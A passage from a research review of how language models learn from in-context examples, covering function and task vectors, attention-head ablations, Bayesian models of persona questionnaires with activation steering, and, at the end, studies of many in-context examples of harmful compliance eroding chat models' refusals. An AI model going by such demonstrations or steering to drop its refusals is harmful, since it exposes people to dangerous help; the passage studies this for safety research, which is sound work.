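The sum from the last step is the function vector for antonyms. In symbols, if f(p)[y] is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt p, and p̃ is the shuffled prompt, a head's score on one prompt is

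f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y].

In an invented example, if "late" has a probability of 0.05 after the shuffled prompt and 0.12 once the experimenter has patched in one head's average activation, that head scores 0.07, the increase in probability. Todd and colleagues built GPT-J's function vectors from only ten of its 448 attention heads.

They tested the vectors by adding them about a third of the way through the network, to prompts with shuffled answers or to prompts with no examples. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translations. It covers only questions the model could answer with ten intact examples, so 100% would mean the vector did as well as the examples.

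| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector seems to do more than make certain words more likely. There is some evidence for that simpler explanation, since converting the plural vector directly into words yields plural nouns, and converting the antonym vector yields "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". But when Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that yielded the same top hundred words, accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. The antonym vector also cannot be a fixed shift in meaning. Such a shift would have to take "hot" to "cold" and "cold" back to "hot", so applying it twice would change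 nothing, which is possible only if the shift is zero. The vectors also stop working when added in late layers. They seem to act as references to procedures that the later layers carry out.

Some of these vectors can be combined by arithmetic. Given a list of countries, adding the vector for "copy the last item" to the vector for "capital of the first item", then subtracting the vector for "copy the first item", should produce the capital of the last country. In GPT-J, this gave the correct answer 60% of the time, compared with 32% for ten ordinary examples of the task. The same method for finding the opposite of the last word in a list was correct only 7% of the time, compared with 25% with examples.

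The vectors also work in text that looks nothing like the examples. GPT-J almost never completed the phrase "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of the word, but with the antonym vector added it did so 67.7% of the time. The vector taken from examples of single words translated into French sometimes made the model continue the whole sentence in French. Because the experimenters inserted the vectors themselves, these results show that later layers can use a vector in a new setting, but they don't show whether a model with the examples in its own prompt would transfer the task to that setting.

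### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently obtained a similar result without selecting any heads. They gave the model examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and took the complete activations at the final arrow in one layer. They then copied these activations over the ones at the arrow in a new prompt that read only "Corn →". The dummy query kept information about corn out of the copied activations, and the new prompt has no examples, so if the model answers "Yellow", the copied activations must have supplied the task.

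Hendel and colleagues tested this procedure on 18 tasks with single-token answers, using seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. It kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that ordinary examples gave, while the same models without examples reached 10% to 20% of it. They also inserted a vector for one task into prompts with examples of another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense but the vector came from examples of "-ing" forms, the model gave the correct "-ing" form 95% of the time. With examples of "next letter" and a vector for "capital letter", it gave the capital 77% of the time. So the later layers relied mainly on the vector even when they could attend to conflicting examples.

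A task vector is a whole state, including traces of the layout and the dummy question, and it replaces the state at the position where it is inserted. A function vector contains only the averaged contributions of chosen heads, and the experimenter adds it to the existing activations without replacing them. The choice of heads makes a large difference when adding. In GPT-J, adding the average of the complete activations raised accuracy without examples on the six tasks from 5.5% to only 9.5%, while adding the function vector raised it to 57.5%.

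Hendel and colleagues conclude that in-context learning compresses the examples into a single vector that represents the rule. This is close to literally true in one toy setting. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on sequences from K different random processes, each with its own probabilities for which symbol follows which. One head built a task vector, and during training the vector's information about which process had generated the sequence approached log₂ K bits, the amount needed to identify one of K processes. Replacing the vector with one from another process made the model predict according to that process. Such a vector would correspond to Xie and colleagues' latent concept. For large models, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the more modest conjecture that a task vector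 is a linear combination of the demonstrations before it. Hendel and colleagues' test cannot distinguish between these two accounts, because a combination of examples could pass it as well as an abstract rule could.

### Which heads few-shot answers depend on

Olsson and colleagues found evidence for induction heads, and Todd and colleagues for what later work calls function-vector heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models, and Llama 2 7B.

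They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they showed the model a sequence of fifty random tokens twice and measured how strongly, during the repeat, the head attended to the token that came after the current token's first appearance. The function-vector score was Todd and colleagues' recovery measure, averaged over many tasks. They then took the top 2% of heads on each score, about twenty of each kind in Llama 2 7B.

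In seven of the twelve models, no head was both an induction head and a function-vector head. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. Function-vector heads were also in slightly deeper layers than induction heads. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the strongest induction heads will therefore also remove some of the model's ability to carry tasks, and an experimenter may wrongly attribute that effect to the loss of induction.

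Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by replacing each one's output with its average over all the tasks, which removes anything specific to the prompt. They disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy with ten examples on 19 tasks that they had not used for scoring. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than disabling induction heads, and the difference was larger in larger models. Disabling induction heads still lowered accuracy more than disabling random ones.

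They then repeated the experiment, but when removing one type of head, they kept the top heads of the other type. With induction heads removed this way, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as they did with random heads removed. Removing function-vector heads still sharply reduced accuracy. Most of the apparent importance of induction heads had come from heads that scored high on both measures.

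Yin and Steinhardt found the opposite pattern for token-loss difference, their name for Olsson and colleagues' comparison of the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. They measured it on 10,000 ordinary documents. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads harmed it more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

These results explain how earlier studies could reach different conclusions from sound experiments. The main reason is that the studies measured different abilities. By the 500th token of a story, names and phrases have come up before, and copying them is a good way to predict what comes next. An antonym prompt is short, and the correct answer is a word that hasn't appeared in it. Researchers called both abilities "in-context learning", so they treated evidence about repeated names as evidence about learning tasks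 from examples. Earlier experiments that removed heads added to the confusion because they did not control for the correlation between the scores. Model size also mattered, because much of the detailed work on induction heads used small models, and in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect. Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, and then measured answers to other few-shot prompts. They chose induction heads by where those heads attend in random text, which is less closely related to the measured outcome. Using separate tasks for selection and measurement reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Even so, induction heads can be removed with almost no loss in performance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea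 that models above a billion parameters answer such prompts by literal copying.

Induction may still matter for how the ability develops. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads only around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them later, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. These heads might instead keep doing both jobs, with their induction scores falling because their attention has spread, but Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does a lot of harm.

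### Heads for recognizing a task and heads for learning it

The ablations measure how much a head matters but not what it contributes. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* goes further for classification tasks, with a method that uses the geometry of the model's final step. To score a possible next token, the model multiplies its last activations by a vector w belonging to that token. The vectors for the labels, say "positive" and "negative", together define a small region of the activation space, which the paper terms the task subspace. If a is a head's output and P is the projection onto that subspace, then

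recognition score = ‖Pa‖,

learning score = average over wrong labels y′ of a · (w_correct − w_y′), divided by ‖Pa‖.

A head that raises "positive" and "negative" equally can have a high recognition score, but its learning score is zero. A high learning score requires a head to separate the right label from the others.

Removing the top 3% of heads on each score had the expected effects. In Llama 3 8B, with eight examples and results averaged over seven datasets, removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but the model still almost always answered with a label. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, leaving no mapping to learn, removing the learning heads had little effect.

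The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% of heads for recognition, but only around the middle for learning. This is expected from how induction heads work. At the final colon of a film-review prompt, an induction head attends to the labels after the earlier colons. It makes all of these labels more likely, which narrows the answer to "positive" or "negative" but doesn't decide between them.

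*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found a matching sequence across layers in seven models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the early layers, previous-token heads help to separate the activations for texts with different correct labels. In later layers, induction heads turn that separation towards the direction that distinguishes one label word from another. Without examples, the activations separate almost as well but line up poorly with the label words. The examples therefore mainly connect a distinction the model already makes to the available labels. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that the set of labels matters more than whether each label is correct.

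The apparent conflict between these classification results and Yin and Steinhardt's may come from differences in the experiments. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* reports large losses of accuracy after the removal of induction heads, but the removed heads included ones that also rank high on recognition. In its main experiments, the answer is also always one of a few labels, which a head can usually copy from the prompt. The paper says Yin and Steinhardt found a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, but they found little overlap, although the scores were correlated.

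The distinction between recognition and learning is harder to apply to antonym tasks. Pan and colleagues count anything that shuffling the answers destroys as learning. By that test, function-vector heads should be learning heads, because Todd and colleagues chose them for their ability to repair shuffled prompts. But a model already encodes which words are opposites, so the examples only have to identify the task, which is recognition in the ordinary sense. The terms fit best when the labels form a small, fixed set.

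The researchers summed the outputs of each kind of head and inserted each sum into prompts without examples. For classification, the outputs of the recognition heads restored accuracy to the level reached with examples. But for writing a short film review with a requested sentiment, the outputs of the learning heads worked better, according to a language model that rated the reviews. An assistant's conduct shows mostly in free-form answers, so recognition heads may be a poor guide to how a model would represent a norm.

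### Heads that oppose the correct answer

Some heads that respond to the examples do not support the answer the examples imply. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Wang showed each model four pairs of digits, labelled A or B by a hidden rule such as "A if the two add up to more than 7", and asked it to label a fifth pair. The rules came from two families, which gave six combinations of model and task.

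Wang first picked out heads whose contribution depended on the example labels, then used pairs of prompts with the same question but different demonstrated rules. A head counted as a "writer" if its direct contribution moved the answer towards the one the rule implied, and as a "canceller" if it moved the answer away. Wang found 54 writers and 27 cancellers across the six combinations. Zeroing the cancellers' outputs raised accuracy on 500 new prompts in every combination, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Zeroing the writers' outputs lowered it in every combination, by 0.6 to 23.4 points.

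The effects of the two groups can cancel out. In the smallest model, on one rule family, removing the writers lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Removing both changed almost nothing, so an experimenter who had only disabled the whole set at once might have concluded that these heads were irrelevant. The same caution applies to any ablation that finds no effect, including Yin and Steinhardt's removal of induction heads.

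The accuracy figures are less certain than the existence of the two groups. The models started at 55% to 61% on a choice between two labels, so they had barely learned the rules. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 7.4. Replacing the writers' outputs with their averages raised accuracy in one rule family, even though these heads are supposed to support the right answer. Wang also used a different procedure from Todd and colleagues to select heads, and it is unknown how much the two selections overlap.

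A head that acts as a canceller in one demonstrated task can support correct answers in another. One group of cancellers from the digit rules supported correct answers on antonym prompts, and removing it considerably lowered the score of the right word. The false induction heads that Halawi and colleagues found, which promote wrong labels, may likewise be useful in other tasks.

### How copying gives way to composition

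Yang and colleagues' test with made-up word endings shows more about how models move beyond copying. Suppose the definitions are "-or" for "big", "-um" for "one" and "-nak" for "many", and the nearest example is "big one zud = zud-or-um". The right answer for "big many wug" is then "wug-or-nak", but a model that copied the endings from the example would answer "wug-or-um". To find out which part of the prompt controls the answer, Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the answer to either the "-um" in the nearest example or the word "many" in the question.

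They applied this to copies of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, saved throughout its training. At first the nearest example had a larger effect than the word in the question, but this reversed between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training. Accuracy on questions with four answer options was still below chance at that point, and rose above it only at about 1.5 trillion tokens. The model could not reliably write the missing form without options until about 3.6 trillion. In two other models, OLMo-3 and Comma, what controlled the answer also changed before the models became accurate. Most of the sixteen series of saved models in the study never passed the accuracy threshold.

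Training experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that models have to learn to combine definitions, rather than already having an ability that copying hides. They further trained a small model with a penalty on ten heads that favoured the copied answer, until those heads barely attended to the misleading ending. The model still never wrote the correct form. In a larger model of 1.7 billion parameters, they replaced 3% of the further training text with documents containing definitions of endings followed by questions that require them. That model went from almost never writing the correct form to nearly always doing so. Ordinary text that contained definitions had no such effect.

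As in Yin and Steinhardt's account of training, a simple mechanism here comes before a more complex one, but the stages are different. Pythia 2.8B, which is in both studies, depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads for its few-shot accuracy, yet it strongly prefers the copied ending. It is also the only model in which adding a function vector failed to restore most of the accuracy lost to shuffled examples. Evidence against copying in one kind of prompt doesn't rule it out in another, because a model can have heads that carry familiar tasks such as antonyms and still copy when a task requires it to combine two definitions it has just read.

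### Short tasks and standards of conduct

These studies examine how a model carries a demonstrated task. None of them tests whether the model has inferred a norm, partly because their methods need a correct answer. Todd and colleagues score a head by the probability of the correct next token, but a norm such as bluntness doesn't determine one. A blunt reply and a courteous one to the question about boiling an egg could both begin with "Seven" and differ only in what follows. Hendel and colleagues list the restriction to single-token answers as a limitation of their study.

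*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on task prompts departs from their expected output on ordinary text. This method doesn't require a right answer, so in principle a researcher could apply it to a run of blunt replies. A head might then rank high because of the subject or length of the replies rather than their bluntness, so the researcher would need to compare them with courteous replies of the same length on the same subjects.

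The head-removal experiments also don't test transfer, because the final question is always of the same kind as the examples. To test it, an experimenter could ask the question about Lisbon after the blunt cooking answers and record what the task-carrying heads add at that point. The experimenter could then patch those outputs into a conversation with courteous cooking answers and see whether the reply about Lisbon becomes blunt. The outputs would need to come from the travel question, because inserting a vector from a cooking question into a travel question would again apply the bluntness where the experimenter chose to put it.

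The models are mostly base models, trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, and most have fewer than 15 billion parameters. A base model has no well-established assistant persona that could counteract the examples. In a chat model, a demonstrated norm competes with the conduct its developers trained, and the heads that carry the antonym task may have little effect on which one the model follows.

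## Persona questionnaires and the accumulation of evidence

Bluntness doesn't determine a single correct next word, so it is hard to study with the methods that located the antonym heads. A yes-or-no questionnaire avoids this problem. Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Is the following statement something you would say?" about a series of statements. The assistant answers "Yes" to "I could happily go a year without hearing a song" and "No" to "A good concert gives me goosebumps." After several more answers like these, the user asks about "I'd rather have silence at a wedding than a band." Someone who dislikes music would say "Yes", so the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" show how closely its answers have come to match that persona.

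The music-hater is invented, but Bigelow and colleagues used this format with 1,000 statements for each of five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Without examples, chat models rarely give these personas' answers, but they can learn to do so almost perfectly from 128 examples or fewer. The matching answer is "Yes" to half of each persona's statements and "No" to the other half, so a model that always gave the same answer would match only half the time.

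Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The examples appeared as earlier turns in which the assistant had answered in character. Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 prompt lengths, from no examples to 128. At each length they drew 100 random sequences of examples, each followed by a random question, and averaged the probability the model gave the matching answer. As examples were added, this average changed little at first, then rose quickly and levelled off near 1.

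### From prior odds to a curve

Bigelow and colleagues explain this shape with the Bayesian account of in-context learning, reduced to two concepts. One is the persona, c, and the other is its complement, c′, which covers every way of answering that doesn't match the persona. With only two concepts, it is convenient to work with odds, the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. For a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives

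p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which describe the model before any examples. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the persona predicts the examples than its complement does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts log odds back into a probability, so p = σ(log odds). Log odds of 0 give a probability of 0.5. One equation in the paper has a stray minus sign here, which would make the probability fall as examples accumulate. Bigelow and colleagues also assume that the model's probability of giving the matching answer equals the probability it assigns to the persona.

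They then take a likelihood for each concept from research on how people learn rules, in which a concept loses a fixed amount of log likelihood for every example that contradicts it. Every answer in these prompts matches the persona, so c loses nothing and c′ loses the same amount for each answer. The log likelihood ratio after N examples is therefore proportional to N, so twenty examples count for exactly twice as much as ten.

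Real models gain less from later examples than this. Earlier work had found that a model's loss on the nth example falls roughly as a power law, which means that it exceeds its final level by an amount A / n^α, with α between 0 and 1 in this model. Adding these amounts over N examples gives approximately

A·N^(1−α) / (1−α) = γN^(1−α), where γ = A / (1−α).

Bigelow and colleagues use this total in place of the linear one. They adapted the discount from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), where the power law describes how loss falls with the amount of training data. The discount does not follow from Bayes' rule, because an ideal learner with the simple likelihood above would count every example in full. This part of the model therefore describes how language models behave without explaining why.

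### Steering as a change in the prior

The second way of changing the answers was activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activations. To find a direction for each persona, Bigelow and colleagues took single questions with either the matching or the opposite answer attached. They averaged each group's activations at one layer and subtracted one average from the other. Because the matching answer is "Yes" only half the time, the difference should mostly reflect the persona rather than the word "Yes". They added m times this direction to the activations while the model processed new prompts. Steering worked best at one layer in each model, such as the twelfth in Llama 3.1 8B.

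Their explanation of steering assumes that the activations are a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular directions, one for each concept. If β is the weight on the persona's direction, they assume that the log odds of the persona equal aβ plus a constant. Adding m copies of the direction raises β by m, which raises the log odds by a·m. The increase is the same whatever the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change in the prior. The complete model is

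log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of its value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Strength of steering; negative values steer away from the persona | Chosen by the experimenter |
| a | Change in log odds for each unit of steering | Fitted |
| b | Log prior odds, with no steering and no examples | Fitted |
| N | Number of in-character examples | Chosen by the experimenter |
| γ | Increase in log odds from the first example | Fitted |
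| α | How quickly later examples lose force | Fitted |

Calling the effect of steering a "prior" is partly an interpretation. Log odds add, so a constant increase could equally represent a fixed amount of extra evidence. The experiment can test whether the effects of steering and examples add, but not whether steering acts like a prior belief or like evidence from the conversation.

One exploratory result complicates the picture of steering and examples moving the model towards the same concept. Bigelow and colleagues also computed steering directions from prompts that already contained examples. The direction changed abruptly once the prompt contained a single example, and after they scaled all the directions to the same length, the new ones had a weaker effect than the original. They describe this as counterintuitive and leave it unexplained. (How steering directions compare with function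 vectors is a separate question.)

### The crossover point

The model predicts how many examples it takes for the persona to become more likely than its complement. This happens when the log odds reach 0, at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose the music-hater has the invented values b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5. Without examples or steering, the model gives the matching answer with a probability of about 0.002. Since 1 − α = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, and N* = (6 / 1.5)² = 16. If steering adds 1.5 to the log odds, the examples only have to supply the remaining 4.5, and N* falls to (4.5 / 1.5)² = 9.

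| Examples | Probability of matching answer, no steering | Probability of matching answer, steering worth +1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 36 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The sigmoid is steepest around 0.5 and nearly flat close to 0 and 1, so the probability can rise quickly in the middle without any sudden change inside the model. Here, the tenth example adds less to the log odds than the first but raises the probability much more. For the same reason, steering that adds 1.5 to the log odds has little visible effect on a prompt with no examples but raises the probability by 32 percentage points with nine or sixteen.

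Negative steering worth −1.5 moves the crossover from 16 examples to (7.5 / 1.5)² = 25. This adds nine examples, whereas positive steering of the same size removed seven, because later examples are discounted and each further step in log odds takes more of them.

### How well the model fits

For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four parameters a, b, γ and α to 725 averages, covering 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. They then left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the parameters to the rest and predicted the missing results. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions correlated with the results at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97.

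Two other chat models gave similar results. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.98 for held-out probabilities and 0.91 for crossovers. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.97 for both. The larger Llama 3.1 70B also reached 0.98 on held-out probabilities, but it began to match the personas after only a few examples. The fit was looser, at 0.87, for traits that a chat model already tends to express, such as an interest in science or music.

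These correlations are high, but the test was fairly easy for two reasons. First, most of the held-out strengths lay between strengths used for fitting, and the fitting data included every prompt length, so the test did not check whether results from a few short prompts can predict results for long ones. Second, the probabilities cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, with long flat stretches near the top, so a formula that gets the general shape right will have a high correlation even if it misses details.

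The linear account of steering also holds only over a limited range. Llama 3.1 8B followed the sigmoid at steering strengths between −3 and 3 for the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the average probability of a matching answer returned to 0.5, even after many examples.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) offer an explanation in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. Transformers rescale their activations before computing the next word, so a large enough added direction outweighs everything else and the output no longer depends on the prompt. If half the right answers in a questionnaire are "Yes", a model that answers every question identically will match the persona half the time on average. The return to 0.5 therefore need not mean that the model has become unsure about its persona.

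Averaging also hides differences between individual prompts. According to the theory, steering adds the same amount to the log odds for every question. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute a steering direction. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between questions and was often the opposite of what was intended. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Braun used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 two-choice datasets from the same collection as the persona statements. Steering worked more reliably when the differences between matching and opposite answers pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that a single direction is often a poor approximation to how the model represents a behaviour.

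Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their model fits averages better than raw data. They compare this to people, whose individual judgements can be poor even when the average over many people is close to optimal. The comparison is reasonable as a description, but a user has one conversation with one sequence of examples, so a predicted crossover of 16 does not mean that behavior in a particular conversation will change at the sixteenth example.

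Steering had no clear effect in some models, including Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model may represent the concept non-linearly or not at all, or that their method may have failed to find the right direction. The theory assumes a usable direction, so these failures limit where it applies, but they provide little evidence about how examples work in the same models.

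Treating each persona as either present or absent is another simplification. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate a story on six emotions after each sentence. Steering Llama towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The distances between emotions in a map built from Llama's own ratings partly predicted these side effects. Personas may overlap similarly, so examples of narcissistic answers might also make Machiavellian ones more likely. A model with only one persona and its complement cannot represent this effect.

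### The same curve without a persona

Bigelow and colleagues found the same curve in an ordinary task, which is the strongest reason not to treat it as evidence of norm inference. They asked the model to classify the sentiment of sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples used the three labels with their meanings exchanged. The steering direction ran from the ordinary labels to the exchanged ones. The same four-parameter formula predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.96. Exchanged labels need more examples, which the formula can accommodate with different values of b, γ and α.

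One would expect this from the derivation, which requires only two concepts and a series of examples that favour one of them. Every step would be the same if c were a labelling rule instead of a persona. A good fit therefore supports the idea that models accumulate evidence in a roughly regular way, but it can't show whether the evidence concerns a task or a norm.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) had already applied one Bayesian formula to both kinds of material in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They tested seven chat models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Their material included the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic questionnaires, true-or-false questions about common knowledge, and multiple-choice questions about logic. Their formula applies Bayes' rule after each example, with a separate parameter for how much an example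 counts. This parameter is the same for every example, unlike the discount in the later model.

Arora and colleagues compared this formula with three curves that have no Bayesian derivation. On the chat models, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.160 to 0.168 for the others, with a plain logistic curve the lowest. They conclude that the behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference, and explicitly do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. The Bayesian formula extrapolated better than the other curves in small models trained on artificial data. When they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, its error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the next best.

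An advantage of the Bayesian formula is that its parameters are interpretable. Arora and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the chat version had lower priors for the three dark personas, but still gave their answers after enough examples. In the later model's terms, chat training made b more negative, so the crossover takes more examples but still occurs.

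The base version was worse at the questionnaires. According to the fits, even if it had fully identified which set of answers the prompt contained, it would give the right answer only 53% to 63% of the time, compared with 98% to 100% for the chat version. Its accuracy was this low for both the personas and their opposites, so it probably had trouble with the questionnaire itself. Arora and colleagues also note that its performance got worse in long prompts.

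Like a sigmoid response to examples, a sigmoid response to steering is not specific to personas. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived one in a simplified language model where a concept is just a set of words. They also steered eleven real models towards twelve concepts, including medicine, mathematics and coding as well as traits such as joy and evil. The amount of the concept in the models' output mostly followed a sigmoid as the steering strength increased.

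### What a longer questionnaire cannot show

A model could treat a persona questionnaire as a classification task, sorting statements into those a music-hater would make and those they would reject, just as it sorts film reviews into positive and negative. This is task inference, and it requires no change in how the model behaves outside the questionnaire. A model that inferred a norm would give the same answers because it had adopted the music-hater's tastes in general.

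More examples do not separate these two possibilities, just as more cooking answers could not separate "blunt about cooking" from "blunt assistant". Bigelow and colleagues' concept c contains both, so the evidence raises their combined weight and lowers that of c′, but does not change their weights relative to each other.

The other explanations also fit the curve, because each would make matching answers more common as the prompt grows. The balance of "Yes" and "No" rules out copying the most common answer, but a model could still find the most similar earlier statement and adapt the answer given there. A close match becomes more likely with more examples in the prompt. The model might also infer that the user wants answers in character, or treat the questionnaire as a game in which it plays a part.

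A transfer test would follow the questionnaire with, for example, a request for help planning a wedding. A model that had taken on the music-hater's tastes might leave out the band without being asked. Bigelow and colleagues always ended their prompts with another statement from the same questionnaire, so they did not measure this kind of transfer.

Some evidence suggests that questionnaire answers are a poor substitute for such a test. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a standard questionnaire on five broad personality traits, then measured risk-taking, honesty, sycophancy or implicit bias in the same conversation. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, only one showed a statistically significant relationship in the expected direction, and two did in the opposite direction. Questions about a specific intention,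 such as being careful in the card game that followed, predicted behaviour much better, with an average correlation of 0.40 on the three tasks other than implicit bias.

Giving the models personas made their questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations, but it did not make their behaviour match those answers. This is evidence against assuming that a model that answers like a narcissist will act like one. It does not show that the effect of Bigelow and colleagues' examples would fail to transfer to behaviour, because Kocielnik and colleagues did not use prompts full of in-character answers. Broad traits also predict specific behaviour only weakly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

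Steering experiments with open-ended requests have given mixed results. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports very little visible effect when a model steered towards a personality trait had to describe a difficult decision or speak to an unhappy customer. But the assessment relied on reading the outputs, and a trait may show only subtly in such answers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used another language model as the judge and did find effects in free text. They computed their steering directions from free-text responses that expressed each concept, so the kind of text used to compute a direction may affect where it works.

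Bigelow and colleagues' model predicts what a proper transfer test should show. Suppose that 30% of the weight on c belongs to a general dislike of music and 70% to a way of answering questionnaires (these numbers are also invented). As examples accumulate, the combined weight approaches 1, but the weight on the general dislike never exceeds 0.3. If only a general dislike of music leads the language model to leave out the band, the probability of leaving it out should follow the same curve as the questionnaire answers, with half of the increase reached at 16 examples, but level off at about 0.3 instead of 1. That plateau would measure how much weight the language model gives to the norm, which can't be determined from the questionnaire curve alone. A plateau at zero would mean that the language model had learned only how to fill in the questionnaire.

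## Mixing harmless and harmful compliance in the examples

The examples in a persona questionnaire are all of one kind, so they can't show how broadly the model generalizes from them. A prompt that mixes two kinds of examples can show more. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but many examples of an assistant complying with such requests can make a model more likely to comply with the next one. One explanation is that the model infers a general norm, "this assistant complies". If so, examples of the assistant explaining how to prune a rose or convert a recipe should have a similar effect, because it complies with those requests too.

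Dai and Patel (2026) tested this generic-compliance hypothesis in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* Their prompts contained both harmless examples, in which the assistant helps with an ordinary request, and harmful ones, in which it helps with a request it should refuse. Each prompt ended with a new harmful request, and they recorded whether the model refused it.

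### Three hypotheses

Let N_b be the number of harmless (benign) examples and N_h the number of harmful ones. The hypotheses differ on which number determines how likely the model is to comply with the final request.

| Hypothesis | Compliance depends on | Swap harmful examples for harmless ones, keeping the total fixed | Add harmless examples, keeping the harmful ones fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total count | N_b + N_h | No change | Same effect as adding harmful ones |
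| Harmful count | N_h only | Compliance falls | No change |
| Joint count | N_b and N_h separately | Depends on their weights | Compliance rises (amplification) or falls (dilution) |

Under the total-count hypothesis, the examples show only that "this assistant complies", so a harmless compliant answer has the same effect as a harmful one. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, harmless examples add no information because a chat model already helps with ordinary requests. Under the joint-count hypothesis, harmless examples could strengthen the effect of harmful ones by making the model more cooperative in general, or weaken it by prompting the model's usual behavior.

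### The design and the regression

Dai and Patel tested four chat models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers also publish its training data and intermediate versions. The 1,404 final requests came from three public benchmarks. Each model answered every request twice per condition, with a new random selection of examples each time, for a total of 2,808 responses per model in each condition.

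In the first experiment, the total was between 4 and 128 examples, and the harmful share was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If only the total matters, compliance should be the same for all five shares. A chi-squared test checks whether the differences between the five rates are larger than chance would produce. The second experiment kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones. Dai and Patel then fitted a logistic regression to about 42,000 responses from each model:

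log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1).

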